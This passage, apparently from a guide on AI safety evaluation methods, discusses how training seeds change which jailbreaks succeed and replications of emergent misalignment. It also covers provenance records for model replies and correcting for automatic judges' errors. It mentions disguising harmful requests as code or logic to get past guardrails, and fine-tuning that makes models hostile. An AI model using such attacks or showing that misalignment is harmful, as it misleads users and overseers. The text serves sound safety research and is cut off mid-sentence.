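Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The pretraining seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly by showing it examples of requests it should refuse. The post-training seed mainly fixes the order of the examples. A and B come from a further round of post-training, so retraining them with new seeds would leave the original pretraining run unchanged.

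Repeating pretraining takes much more compute than repeating post-training. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model and about 30 to post-train one. Most safety studies that vary a training seed therefore vary only the post-training seed.

Earlier work gave some reason to think this was enough. *PolyPythias* (2025) pretrained models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found language modelling largely stable, with some exceptions. But none of those models had learned to refuse. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) suggests that pretraining differences can stay hidden until late in post-training. It compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last stretch of text. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, the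 branches refused at similar rates. They then went through identical direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones. After that, all but one of the other branches differed significantly from the branch that had finished on safety-related text.

### 150 models from 25 data recipes

Chang and colleagues asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes, each a particular choice and filtering of text. For each recipe they took three 1-billion-parameter base models with different pretraining seeds, and post-trained each one with two seeds:

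25 recipes × 3 pretraining seeds × 2 post-training seeds = 150 models

The team sent every model the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts and sampled 20 replies to each at temperature 1.0. An automatic judge, WildGuard, labelled each reply as a refusal or not. This gave each model a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt, and they measured the correlation between each pair of profiles.

Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would not correlate at exactly 1. To remove this noise, Chang and colleagues used a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

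corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρₐ × ρ_b)

Here ρₐ and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles. To estimate each one, the team correlated the rates from the model's odd-numbered replies with the rates from its even-numbered replies. If that correlation is h, the reliability of all 20 replies is 2h / (1 + h). Suppose h is 0.89 for both models, which makes both reliabilities 0.94. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.76 then gives 0.76 / 0.94, or about 0.81.

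| What the two models share | What differs | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | Pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order in the table held for all 25 recipes. The pattern was distinctive enough that, given a model with one post-training seed, the team could identify the model from the same pretraining run among 75 candidates every time.

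Most attacks carried over between two models pretrained separately with the same recipe, but their ranking was less stable. The prompts that worked best on one model drew non-refusals only about 7% less often from the other. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most successful on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training seed, but in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs.

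WildGuard is a weak point in the study because it often missed refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 53%, but a human audit suggests the rate was about 28%. Repeated errors on near-identical replies could also make two models from one pretraining run look more alike than they are. To check this, two authors labelled 1,200 replies from four models without seeing WildGuard's labels. Sharing a pretraining run still raised the correlation by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is less certain.

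### What one model per recipe gets wrong

The pretraining data matters more when someone choosing a dataset cares only about how often the resulting models fail. By WildGuard's labels, corrected for the judge's errors, the recipe explained about 49% of the variation in average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run 32% and the post-training seed 19%. The interval for the recipe's share is very wide, from 12% to 70%, and with a different judge, the recipe explained only 23% and the pretraining run 49%.

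Comparing one model per recipe was still an unreliable way to rank recipes. Chang and colleagues compared recipes in pairs, using one model from each, and checked the order against the averages of all six models per recipe. The single models gave the wrong order in 23.4% of comparisons, and in 14.8% even when the recipes' averages differed by at least 2 points. Both percentages may be slightly low because each six-model average includes the model being tested.

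Comparisons of single models are wrong this often because chance shifts a model's rate about as much as its recipe does. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Pretraining runs added a standard deviation of 2.7 points and post-training seeds added 2.1, for a combined standard deviation of about 3.4 (√(2.7² + 2.1²)). The table gives the standard error, the typical distance between a recipe's measured average and its true one, for different numbers of runs.

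| Pretraining runs | 1 post-training seed each | 2 seeds each | 4 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 points | 3.11 points | 2.93 points |
| 2 | 2.43 points | 2.20 points | 2.07 points |
| 3 | 1.99 points | 1.79 points | 1.69 points |

Three pretraining runs with one post-training seed each reduce the error from 3.44 to 1.99 points. Four post-training seeds on a single pretraining run reduce it only to 2.93, because they average out only the post-training noise. By the same calculation, reducing the error to 1 point would take 12 pretraining runs.

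*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares social bias across the same 25 recipes, using only the default seed for each. The 23.4% figure is for jailbreaks and may not apply to bias, but with one seed per recipe, readers can't tell which differences between recipes would appear again with another seed. The DataDecide models trained with the other seeds are already public, so checking would require no new pretraining.

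### Running the same seed again

A new seed changes the initial weights and the order of the training text. To test whether these changes explain why runs differ, Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, keeping the initial weights and text order the same.

The three same-seed runs resembled the original only slightly more than a run from a new seed would. After post-training, models from these runs correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same data recipe, models from different seeds correlated at 0.814, and models sharing one pretraining run correlated at 0.985. Reusing only the initial weights, or only the data order, made no detectable difference.

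In a short test with three runs from the same seed, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights already differed after the first training step, by a few parts per million overall. After 100 steps the difference had grown to about 2%. By the end of full pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run from a different seed. The likely cause is rounding and the order of additions, which also make greedy decoding vary, but the team didn't isolate the calculation responsible. It hadn't switched on any deterministic training mode, so the result applies to training as most laboratories do it.

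*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found something similar with a smaller model, Pythia-160M. In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's traits by training on seemingly unrelated data that the other produced. The researchers retrained Pythia-160M from its original seed, and traits passed between the rerun and the original only about as well as between models that shared initial weights but saw the training text in a different order.

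Training runs with the same seed can produce different models, so a recorded seed is not enough for another team to rebuild a checkpoint, and the original team has to keep the weights. This variation also weakens the protection from taking training seeds from a public beacon, because a team could rerun a seed until it got a result it liked. The plan should fix the number of runs as well as the seeds, and the team should report any run that it restarts.

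### Predictions that turned out wrong

Chang and colleagues registered each prediction, and a rule for interpreting the result, before running the experiment that tested it. Their paper lists each prediction beside its result.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The data recipe affects which prompts succeed at least as much as the pretraining seed does. | The reverse: a drop of 0.032 for the recipe and 0.173 for the seed. |
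| Sharing a pretraining run matters less as models get larger. | Gaps of 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. |
| Models from one pretraining run correlate above 0.811 even if their safety training data differ. | 0.558 |
| A model's profile identifies its pretraining run at least 95% of the time. | 75 out of 75 |

The first row is the paper's main finding, and it is the opposite of what its authors predicted in the register. That prediction makes it hard to suspect them of setting out to show that seeds matter and picking a measure on which they do.

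The result in the third row limits the main finding. The team replaced the safety examples in post-training with the same number from other public datasets. Among models trained on the new examples, sharing a pretraining run still raised the correlation by 0.178, which the body of the paper reports as support. But models from the same pretraining run correlated at only 0.558 when one was trained on the old safety examples and the other on the new. Under the preregistered rule, a result this low restricts the claim to models with the same safety training. The paper restricts its claim accordingly but reports the 0.558 only in an appendix, though the register makes it easy to find.

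Much of the drop came from prompts in the WildJailbreak collection, where the correlation was 0.390. The original safety data included training examples from that collection and the replacement did not. The correlation was 0.821 on jailbreaks written by people. Which jailbreaks succeed therefore depends heavily on the safety data too, at least where the test prompts resemble the training examples.

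A poor analysis also stayed in the paper because it was registered. The team had planned to group pairs of jailbreak templates by the gap in their average success, then count how often their order reversed between two models. Those averages included both of the models being compared, which inflates the count. For templates 2 to 5 points apart, the planned method gave a reversal rate of 58.5% between pretraining runs. After seeing this, the team instead grouped pairs by one template's lead over the other on a single model and got 43.4%. The team reports both numbers and says which came later. The paper lists 11 changes to registered plans and 11 analyses that the team chose after seeing data.

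The models in the study have at most 1 billion parameters, far fewer than most chat products use. The results show no steady trend across the three sizes, so they provide little basis for predicting results in larger models. Testing larger models directly would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each. All 150 models in the study also come from one family of pretraining runs, and their post-training stopped before the reinforcement learning that many developers add.

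### Five fine-tunes of one recipe

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, in versions without safety-related questions. They trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset, changing only the seed, and tested them on 440 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data.

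In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests between models with the same data and settings. Fraser and colleagues sampled these replies at temperature 0.7, so some of the gap comes from sampling. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, and five such scores would typically span less than 0.05. The training seed probably accounts for much of the rest. Other recipes should usually vary less, because the team picked out this case as the largest.

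Every combination still ended up more harmful than its starting model, so the five seeds support the claim that this kind of fine-tuning weakened these two models' refusals. But variation between seeds could mislead a study of defences. If a model trained without a new safety method scored 0.82 for harmfulness and one trained with it scored 0.73, the difference could be due to the seed alone, because two seeds of the same undefended recipe produced the same gap.

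A result that holds across seeds may not hold on other benchmarks. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-8B on school mathematics. After fine-tuning, the model was much less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench, the benchmark that Fraser and colleagues used, but more harmful on another set of harmful requests.

A few runs also give only a rough estimate of how much a training recipe's results vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek with three seeds. Two runs reached about 76% accuracy and the third reached 68.7%. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. By the paper's calculation, confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per condition, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

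Early agreement between runs can also be misleading. *CRAX* (2026) trained simulated robots with safety limits, using 20 seeds per method. On average, the 95% interval shrank from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20.

### Emergent misalignment on one seed but not the other

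These problems affect how to read a large replication of emergent misalignment, the finding by Betley and colleagues that training on insecure code can make a model hostile or dangerous in other contexts. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. For each of two seeds, they fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured the effect as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

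Schreiber and Goldstein count emergent misalignment as consistent if the effect is significant at the 5% level on both seeds. Two models met this standard, and three had a significant effect on only one seed. Six had no significant effect on either seed, and the remaining model had no result for the second seed. The table lists the five models with at least one significant effect.

| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | Average | Verdict |
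|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | 3.74 | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | 1.12 | Consistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | 1.82 | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | 1.53 | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | 0.67 | Inconsistent |

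Llama-3.1-70B missed the "consistent" group by a margin of 0.001 in its p-value. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger effect than Qwen3-235B on both seeds, but its scores were noisier, so one of its results was not significant. The labels partly reflect how precisely the study measured each model.

Requiring two significant results also makes it easy to miss a real effect. Suppose a model becomes misaligned and the test has a 70% chance of detecting this in each run. Both runs will be significant in 49% of cases, only one in 42% and neither in 9%, so about half of such models would not qualify as consistent. The figure of 2 in 12 is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many open models are susceptible.

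Each p-value comes from comparing many completions from one insecure checkpoint with many from one secure checkpoint, so a small p-value shows only that those two checkpoints differ. Testing whether training on insecure code generally misaligns a model requires treating each seed as one observation. With only two observations, even DeepSeek-V3.1's average of 3.74 has a 95% interval from about −4.9 to 12.4. That effect is convincing because it is much larger than the differences between seeds across the other models, a comparison that cannot be made with two results from a single model.

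The results for the six models without a significant effect also differ in how large an effect they leave possible. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seed 100, the effect of 0.22 and its p-value imply a 90% interval that ends at about 0.6, so a large effect on that pair of checkpoints is unlikely. For GPT-OSS-20B on seed 200, the same calculation gives an upper end of about 1.3, which is consistent with an effect as large as the average for Qwen3-235B. Calling the effect absent would require an equivalence margin and enough seeds to show that the average effect lies inside it.

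The same issue affects Schreiber and Goldstein's proposed remedy of stopping training early. They define a safe checkpoint as the latest one without a significant difference between the insecure and secure copies, so a noisy measurement can make a checkpoint look safe. The safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B also changed with the seed, from step 24 of 40 on one to step 12 on the other. A developer who found step 24 in the first run and reused it in the second would have stopped after misalignment had appeared.

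### Benchmarks with one run per cell

Large comparisons still often train each model once. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, using one seed for each of the 104 combinations. They tested each fine-tune on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. They calculated intervals that account for the choice of items but not for the training seed, and they describe the separations between models as "lower bounds on the total uncertainty". More seeds would have needed far more computing time.

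The ranking of models is less sensitive to the seed than the individual cells are, because each model's score is an average over 13 fine-tunes. Suppose retraining changed each cell's score with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation would then be about 0.014 for the average of 13 cells and about 0.02 for the difference between two models. Gemma-3-4B (0.217) and Qwen3-32B (0.197), neighbours in the ranking that the study treats as separate, also differ by 0.02. Ministral-3-14B, at 0.565, would stay well ahead of the others.

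Domingues and colleagues also trained a harmless control for 12 of the 13 datasets, using the same seed as the harmful version. They argue that training randomness therefore cannot cause a difference between the two. But the difference can still depend on which seed they share, even though a shared seed gives both versions the same starting conditions. Schreiber and Goldstein's effects are differences of this kind, and for Llama-3.1-70B the effect doubled from one seed to the other.

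Other studies use partial checks. For *SHARD* (2026), a safety-training method, the researchers lacked the resources to retrain their models, so they sampled new replies from the same ones, which they acknowledge is no substitute. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated one kind of fine-tune five times on resampled documents. Any two of the five training sets shared more than 80% of their documents, so the paper treats the variation it found as a minimum. For *HARC* (2026), another safety-training method, the researchers trained their own method with three seeds and the competing methods with one. This shows whether their own result is stable, but a competing method could still have done worse because of an unlucky seed.

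Retraining both methods in a comparison is more informative. *DACE* (2026) compares three seeds of its safety-training method with three of an earlier one on a single model. The differences in safety between the methods were far larger than the variation between seeds, but the paper treats their ranking on harmless requests and instruction following as noise. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports averages over three seeds for nearly all its experiments, so repeated runs are feasible for at least some fine-tuning studies.

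For A and B, the team could run each fine-tuning recipe five times and treat each resulting checkpoint's compliance rate as one observation. If runs vary by 2.1 points, as the post-training seeds did in Chang and colleagues' study, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 3 points either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish a 6-point effect from zero. The result would still apply to only one base model. To claim that deleting refusals makes models in general less safe, the team would have to repeat the comparison on several base models from separate pretraining runs.

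## Recording where each response came from

The team fine-tunes a model five times with each of two recipes, then sends 400 requests to each of the ten checkpoints and collects 4,000 replies. If a script loads one checkpoint twice, or a length limit cuts off half the replies, the compliance rates may still look plausible. To find such errors, the team needs a provenance record for every reply and a manifest that lists all the records.

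### The record for one reply

The table shows one record from the invented study. The first attempt returned an empty response, so the software followed the registered rule and retried once with seed 2042.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Checkpoint B, request 137, attempt 2 | Which planned reply is this? |
| Model requested | "fine-tune-b" | Which model did the script ask for? |
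| Model served | Weight file with hash 9f2c… | Which weights produced the reply? |
| Prompt | Full text after the chat template; hash 41d8… | What did the model read? |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, at most 512 tokens | How did the software choose tokens? |
| Sampling seed | Derived from 2042 and the request number | Which random draws did it use? |
| Software | vLLM 0.19, batch-invariant mode on, caching off; code version 7be0… | Which programs ran, and in which mode? |
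| Hardware | One NVIDIA H100 | Which machine would repeat the calculation? |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | When did the model reply? |
| Raw output | Full, unedited text; hash c35a… | What did the model write? |
| Stop reason | End of reply | Did the model finish, or did a limit or filter stop it? |
| Earlier attempts | One, empty, kept as its own record | Did anyone discard a reply? |
| Judge | Named version; hash of instructions 88e1…; label "compliance" | What labelled the reply, and how? |

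Evaluation software can fill in many of these fields. For each run, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's package, logs the model's name, the generation settings, package versions and every item's messages and scores. A team that runs its own fine-tunes still has to add the hash of the weights, since a name like "fine-tune-b" could refer to any file.

The same ambiguity affects public models. Gringras requested one model as "mistral-large-latest", a name that does not identify a fixed version. Owners of open-weight models can also upload new files under an old name, so Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, logged the exact revision each name pointed to, along with the code version, GPU, driver software and installed packages. This registered reproduction used four open-weight models and two sets of mathematics problems to test an earlier finding that the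 pattern of a model's uncertainty while it reasons predicts whether its answer is right.

The record needs to include the whole prompt because a description is rarely enough to reconstruct it. The paper that Cochran set out to reproduce mentions a system prompt but doesn't quote it, so nobody can tell whether the two studies used the same one. Software can also drop text before it reaches the model, as the map-reduce scaffold did with the answer options. Gringras could see where they disappeared from the logged text of each call. Markers for the options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the step that splits up the question, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the steps that answer the parts. Gringras recommends this check for audits of AI agents and notes that no standard version exists.

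Missing prompt records can hide even larger effects when a pipeline contains several models. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied guardrails, programs that screen requests before they reach a chat model. They disguised harmful requests as computer code or formal logic and counted how many of the pipeline's refusals came from one guardrail. The guardrail accounted for 41% to 45% of refusals when it received the disguised text, as it would in real use, and 99% when the test software gave it the plain request instead. An ordinary results table would describe both set-ups in the same words, so researchers have to record the guardrail's input as well as the chat model's.

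### Empty, unfinished and discarded text

An empty reply can come from a provider's filter, a length limit or a failed connection. Of the 625 empty replies that Gringras excluded, 519 had reached the output limit. Zhang and colleagues instead counted empty replies as refusals. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's filter returned nothing for 82% to 93% of the requests disguised as code, so almost all of the measured safety on those requests came from the filter. Either rule can be reasonable, but excluding empty replies reduces the total, and counting them as refusals makes the model look safer. If the record includes a stop reason, readers can see how much the choice matters.

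Unfinished replies are harder to notice because they contain text. In Cochran's study, a limit of 600 tokens cut off 36.0% of the main model's reasoning on the harder problems, and a limit of 1,280 cut off 3.2%. The original paper used a limit of 512 tokens and reports no truncation rate. At that limit, Cochran's software cut off 45.0%. In a safety study, the judge may label a reply a refusal if it begins with warnings and reaches the limit before giving any usable instructions.

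On the refusal benchmark that Gringras used, 695 of the 1,656 Gemini replies with detailed logs ran to at least 1,000 tokens, close to the study's limit of 1,024. For GPT-5.2, only 30 of 1,784 replies were that long. A stop reason for each reply would show how many of these were incomplete, which can't be determined from length alone.

Keeping the raw text lets researchers answer questions they think of later. Zhang and colleagues could separate the guardrail's refusals from the chat model's without running anything again, because they had stored every reply and the guardrail always returned the same fixed sentence. One of Cochran's measures of uncertainty may have treated finished and unfinished reasoning differently, but Cochran had not kept most of the generated text needed to check. Cochran could test another concern, about how the study decided which answers were correct, only on a later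 sample for which the reasoning had been saved.

The date is the simplest field to store, but most papers omit it. Gringras cites an audit of 4,766 academic papers that evaluate language models, in which only 18.4% stated when the evaluation took place. If a hosted model keeps the same name through several updates, the date may be the only evidence of which version produced a response.

### Counting before analysing

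The first check compares the number of records with the number the design requires:

expected records = checkpoints × requests × settings × seeds

With ten checkpoints, 400 requests, one setting and one seed, the team expects 4,000 final replies. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), which tested whether small coding models repair failed programs more often when they receive details of the error, allowed unblinded analysis only once the actual number of records matched the expected number. One experiment compared three versions of a model on 40 tasks with four attempts each, so it needed 480 records. If any were missing, the software generated only those attempts. Programs that timed out or could not be read counted as failures, not as missing data, so a model's score could not rise because those results were left out.

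The total number of records can be correct even when some are duplicated or missing. Cochran planned 7,276 records. After a crash, the software processed one problem a second time, which left 501 records for a set of 500 problems. Another crash destroyed a record from a different set while the software was writing it. The two errors cancelled out, so a check of the total would have found the planned 7,276. Checking each combination of model and problem reveals both errors.

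The two copies of the repeated problem had different answers although both used seed 0, so the choice of which to keep could change the result. Cochran decided to keep the first copy before calculating the effect of that choice. The accuracy gap in that part of the study moved from 7.52 to 7.50 points. The software did not allow the lost record to be regenerated because the configuration's hash had changed, solely due to a new optional setting that this run didn't use. The study therefore reports 7,275 records. A team can avoid this kind of hash mismatch by using one frozen copy of its code throughout data collection.

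Counts are also more reliable than a program's status messages. One of the crashes stopped Cochran's study after three of its eight parts, but a script still printed that the run was complete.

When the manifest and the results contain different numbers of cases, the manifest may be wrong. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, the program that compiled the results stopped because the manifest listed 1,224 cases for one test and the results contained 2,448. The frozen evaluation plan called for four versions of each case, but the formula in the manifest had used two. The correction changed two fields, and the original manifest remains public. The test scores were already visible, but the correct number came from the earlier plan, so the decision didn't depend on them.

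### Comparing prompts, settings and weights

In the comparison of A and B, request 137 should have the same prompt hash for all ten checkpoints. If one hash differs, that checkpoint received a different prompt, perhaps because the software applied another chat template. The team can also list every field that differs between the A and B records. Apart from the outputs and labels, only the model's identity, the time and the number of attempts should vary. The seed should differ only where a reply needed a second attempt. If B ran with a limit of 1,024 tokens and A with 512, part of the 6-point effect could come from the longer replies.

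These comparisons work only if the record includes everything that can change. Zhang and colleagues stored the code version, decoding settings, judge model, a hash of the judge's configuration, the benchmark and the range of prompts for each cell. A program then built the manifest from those fields, so nobody had to copy them by hand. Even so, some cells with identical recorded defence settings were different experiments. In one case, an extra system message was set outside the part of the configuration that described the defence. In another, two folders had the same name for a step, but one experiment put the harmful request only in an image and the other also put it in the text.

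When Zhang and colleagues first grouped repeated runs by the obvious fields, the attack success rate appeared to change by 43, 44 and 51 points between collections. After they separated the different experiments, the rate changed by at most 10 points in 18 cells with genuine repeats, with a median of 2. A hash of the complete input, including system messages and images, would have separated the experiments automatically. Without the correction, readers might have concluded that hosted models were changing far more from day to day than they were.

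A matching weight hash shows which file was on the disk, but the software may have failed to use it. This is a particular risk with adapters, small sets of extra weights that a fine-tune adds to an unchanged base model. İşcan checked that the same seed gave different output with the adapter switched on, and that switching it off restored the base model's output byte for byte. In the main result, the model trained on real errors and the base model each solved 8 of the 40 tasks. The check mattered because an adapter that never loaded could also have produced a tie.

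İşcan also rebuilt a sample of prompts from the study's code and required their hashes to match the stored ones. The study reports such audits separately from the statistical result, and a significant effect does not count if an audit fails. One test of an early component has failed since an upgrade to version 2.12 of Torch, the software library that runs the models. İşcan lists this as an open defect that weakens the component's reproducibility. Without the version number, another team would have little chance of finding the cause.

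### Running a known calculation on every machine

Two computers with the same recorded hardware and software can still behave differently. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* trained sixty small systems on rented machines. To catch such differences, each machine first had to repeat a short reference training run and match the stored result bit for bit.

Passing the test shows agreement only on that calculation. In a further check, a second machine exactly reproduced one system's state after three training updates, but full training took 20,000 updates. Small differences could have appeared later, as they did when Chang and colleagues repeated pretraining from the same seed.

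For a safety study, the team could send the same 20 harmless requests to checkpoint A under greedy decoding at the start of each session. If the team uses its own hardware and deterministic software, all 20 output hashes should match the stored ones. If any differed, the team would know to stop before generating thousands of replies under changed conditions.

### Recomputing the published numbers

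The last check is to recalculate every percentage in the paper from the records. For each one, the team should have a script that selects the relevant records, applies the exclusions and does the calculation. The script should also produce the sample sizes, which people often round. Zhang and colleagues had 100 prompts in every cell except one, which had 99, and their generated manifest lists the exception.

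Recomputing a result requires knowing which reply each label describes. Gringras had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, check a sample of the first judge's labels. The saved file has 3,975 rows but covers only 3,496 different replies, and the rows do not contain the identifiers of the requests sent to the judge. Gringras rebuilt the prompts and searched the logs for matching requests, but 905 rows had more than one possible match, so nobody can trace every label to the exact call that produced it. One more identifier per row would have made this possible. Anyone can still use the stored labels to recompute the agreement between the judges, which is 94.7% over the 3,451 rows that Gringras used.

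### The wrong Gemini model and 66 wrong prompts

Gringras found two serious errors by comparing the stored model names and prompts with the study's protocol. Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered all 2,000 sycophancy requests meant for Gemini 3 Pro (500 items in each of four configurations). In 66 of GPT-5.2's sycophancy records, the stored prompt belonged to another item, so scoring the reply against the listed item's answer key could mark a good answer as bad or a bad one as good.

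Counting could not have found either error, because the dataset had exactly the planned number of records:

6 models × 4 configurations × 2,617 cases = 62,808

The October version excludes both groups, so it has no sycophancy results for Gemini. This makes it misleading to compare Gemini's overall score with the others. When used directly, Gemini gave safe answers 89.6% of the time, the highest rate of the six models, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 85.2%. But Gemini's rate covers only three benchmarks and omits sycophancy, which had the lowest scores. If Gemini had resisted sycophancy at the other models' average rate of 33.8%, its overall score would have been about 79%.

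Checking during data collection could have saved those 2,000 results. The physics study's rule was to stop when the returned model name differed from the registered one. That rule could have halted Gringras's run at the first wrong reply, provided the service correctly named the model that replied. Checking stored records afterwards lets researchers remove bad data, but the intended model may no longer be available to generate replacements.

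### Accurate hashes of incomplete records

A hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If a team deletes 40 awkward replies and then hashes the rest, every file will match its hash. The files will also match if a script writes the wrong model name into each record before the team hashes them.

Linking the records makes later deletions visible. If rₙ is the nth record, the software can compute

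hₙ = Hash(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

so that each hash depends on all the records before it. Removing record 137 changes every hash from that point on. The team can deposit the final hash with an outside archive, as some teams do with the hash of a registered plan, and then it can no longer alter the sequence unnoticed. This still doesn't reveal a separate run that the team never added to the sequence. Registering the list of expected records beforehand helps, because the team then has to explain any gap, but a complete practice run could remain hidden.

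File times, like Git commit dates, come from the researcher's own computer, so they don't protect against a dishonest researcher, but they can still document an honest mistake precisely. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, file times show that 59 of the 60 evaluations ran before the last system had finished training. Code-repository records also show that the correction to the manifest came 33 seconds before the start of the program that issued the final verdicts, whereas the researcher's notes had given only an approximate time.

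In the same study, reference runs determined which rented machines could start training, but the transcripts of those runs no longer exist. The paper acknowledges that outsiders therefore cannot confirm that these checks took place. Saving a few kilobytes of text per machine would have avoided this.

Users cannot hash the weights of a hosted model, and once the provider withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the study, even with a complete record. Zhang and colleagues wanted to collect new results for five combinations of model and attack under realistic conditions, but Google withdrew Gemini 2.0 Flash before they could. Two of the five rows in their table therefore have no realistic result for one of the defences. Other researchers can still rescore the stored replies from a withdrawn model.

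### Who should hold the replies

Rescoring requires the text, and safety researchers often have good reasons not to publish it. If B gave working instructions for a weapon, posting its 72 compliant replies would spread the harm the study set out to measure. The team could publish the labels and hashes instead. Readers could then recompute the 18%, but they could not try a stricter judge or check whether half-answers had counted as compliance. The disputed replies are usually among those withheld, so readers cannot check the judge's work where its errors matter most.

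Under controlled access, an archive keeps the full text and lets approved researchers read it. The archive could also run an outsider's judge on the replies and return only the labels, which would let more people test the result without seeing the instructions. Someone has to pay for the archive and decide who may use it. Controlled access also does not guarantee that the record is complete, because the archive holds only what the team deposits.

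Third-party logging addresses completeness more directly. The team sends its requests through a service that someone else runs, and the service keeps its own dated copy of each request and reply. The team cannot quietly delete a bad run, although it could still make other runs outside the service. This suits hosted models, whose requests already travel over a network. A team that runs open weights on its own machines would have to give the logging service some control over those machines.

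Sending requests through an intermediary service can also affect the results. Gringras reached Gemini through OpenRouter and two Google services. The software could not read 3.0% of the multiple-choice answers from OpenRouter, compared with 0.6% from each Google service. OpenRouter's calls had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which may explain some of the gap. The record should therefore name the route as well as the model.

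For A and B, it is reasonable to register the list of 4,000 expected records, deposit the final hash with an outside archive on the day the run ends, and publish every field except the text of the compliant replies. The archive can hold that text under controlled access. Independent logging is worth the extra work when the people running the study have a strong interest in the result, as when a company tests its own model before release.

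## Turning scored responses into an effect with an error bar

The team now has all 4,000 labelled replies, from 400 requests to each of ten checkpoints, five per recipe. Subtracting one recipe's compliance rate from the other's gives an effect. Before publishing it, the team has to allow for the judge's mistakes and estimate how much the difference could have varied by chance.

### Correcting for a judge of known error

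A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly compliant replies that it labels as compliance. Its specificity is the share of truly safe replies that it labels as safe. If the true compliance rate is θ, the judge will on average report

observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts correct detections and the second counts false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

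true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 30% of replies as compliant, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the true compliance rate is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 20%. Of 1,000 replies, 200 comply, and the judge flags 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 120 of the 800 safe replies, which makes 300 flags in all. This judge would overstate any true rate below 60%, because below that rate its false alarms outnumber the cases it misses.

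The denominator, here 0.75, is Youden's J. If the judge makes the same errors in both conditions, the observed difference is J times the true one, so an observed effect of 6 points corresponds to a true effect of 8 points. Dividing by J increases the effect and its standard error by the same factor, so the correction does not make a weak result significant.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a calibration sample of replies that the judge has also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, carry the uncertainty in those estimates into the final interval. Write p for the observed rate, n for the number of judged replies, q₁ and q₀ for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of compliant and safe replies in the calibration sample. The variance of the corrected rate is then about

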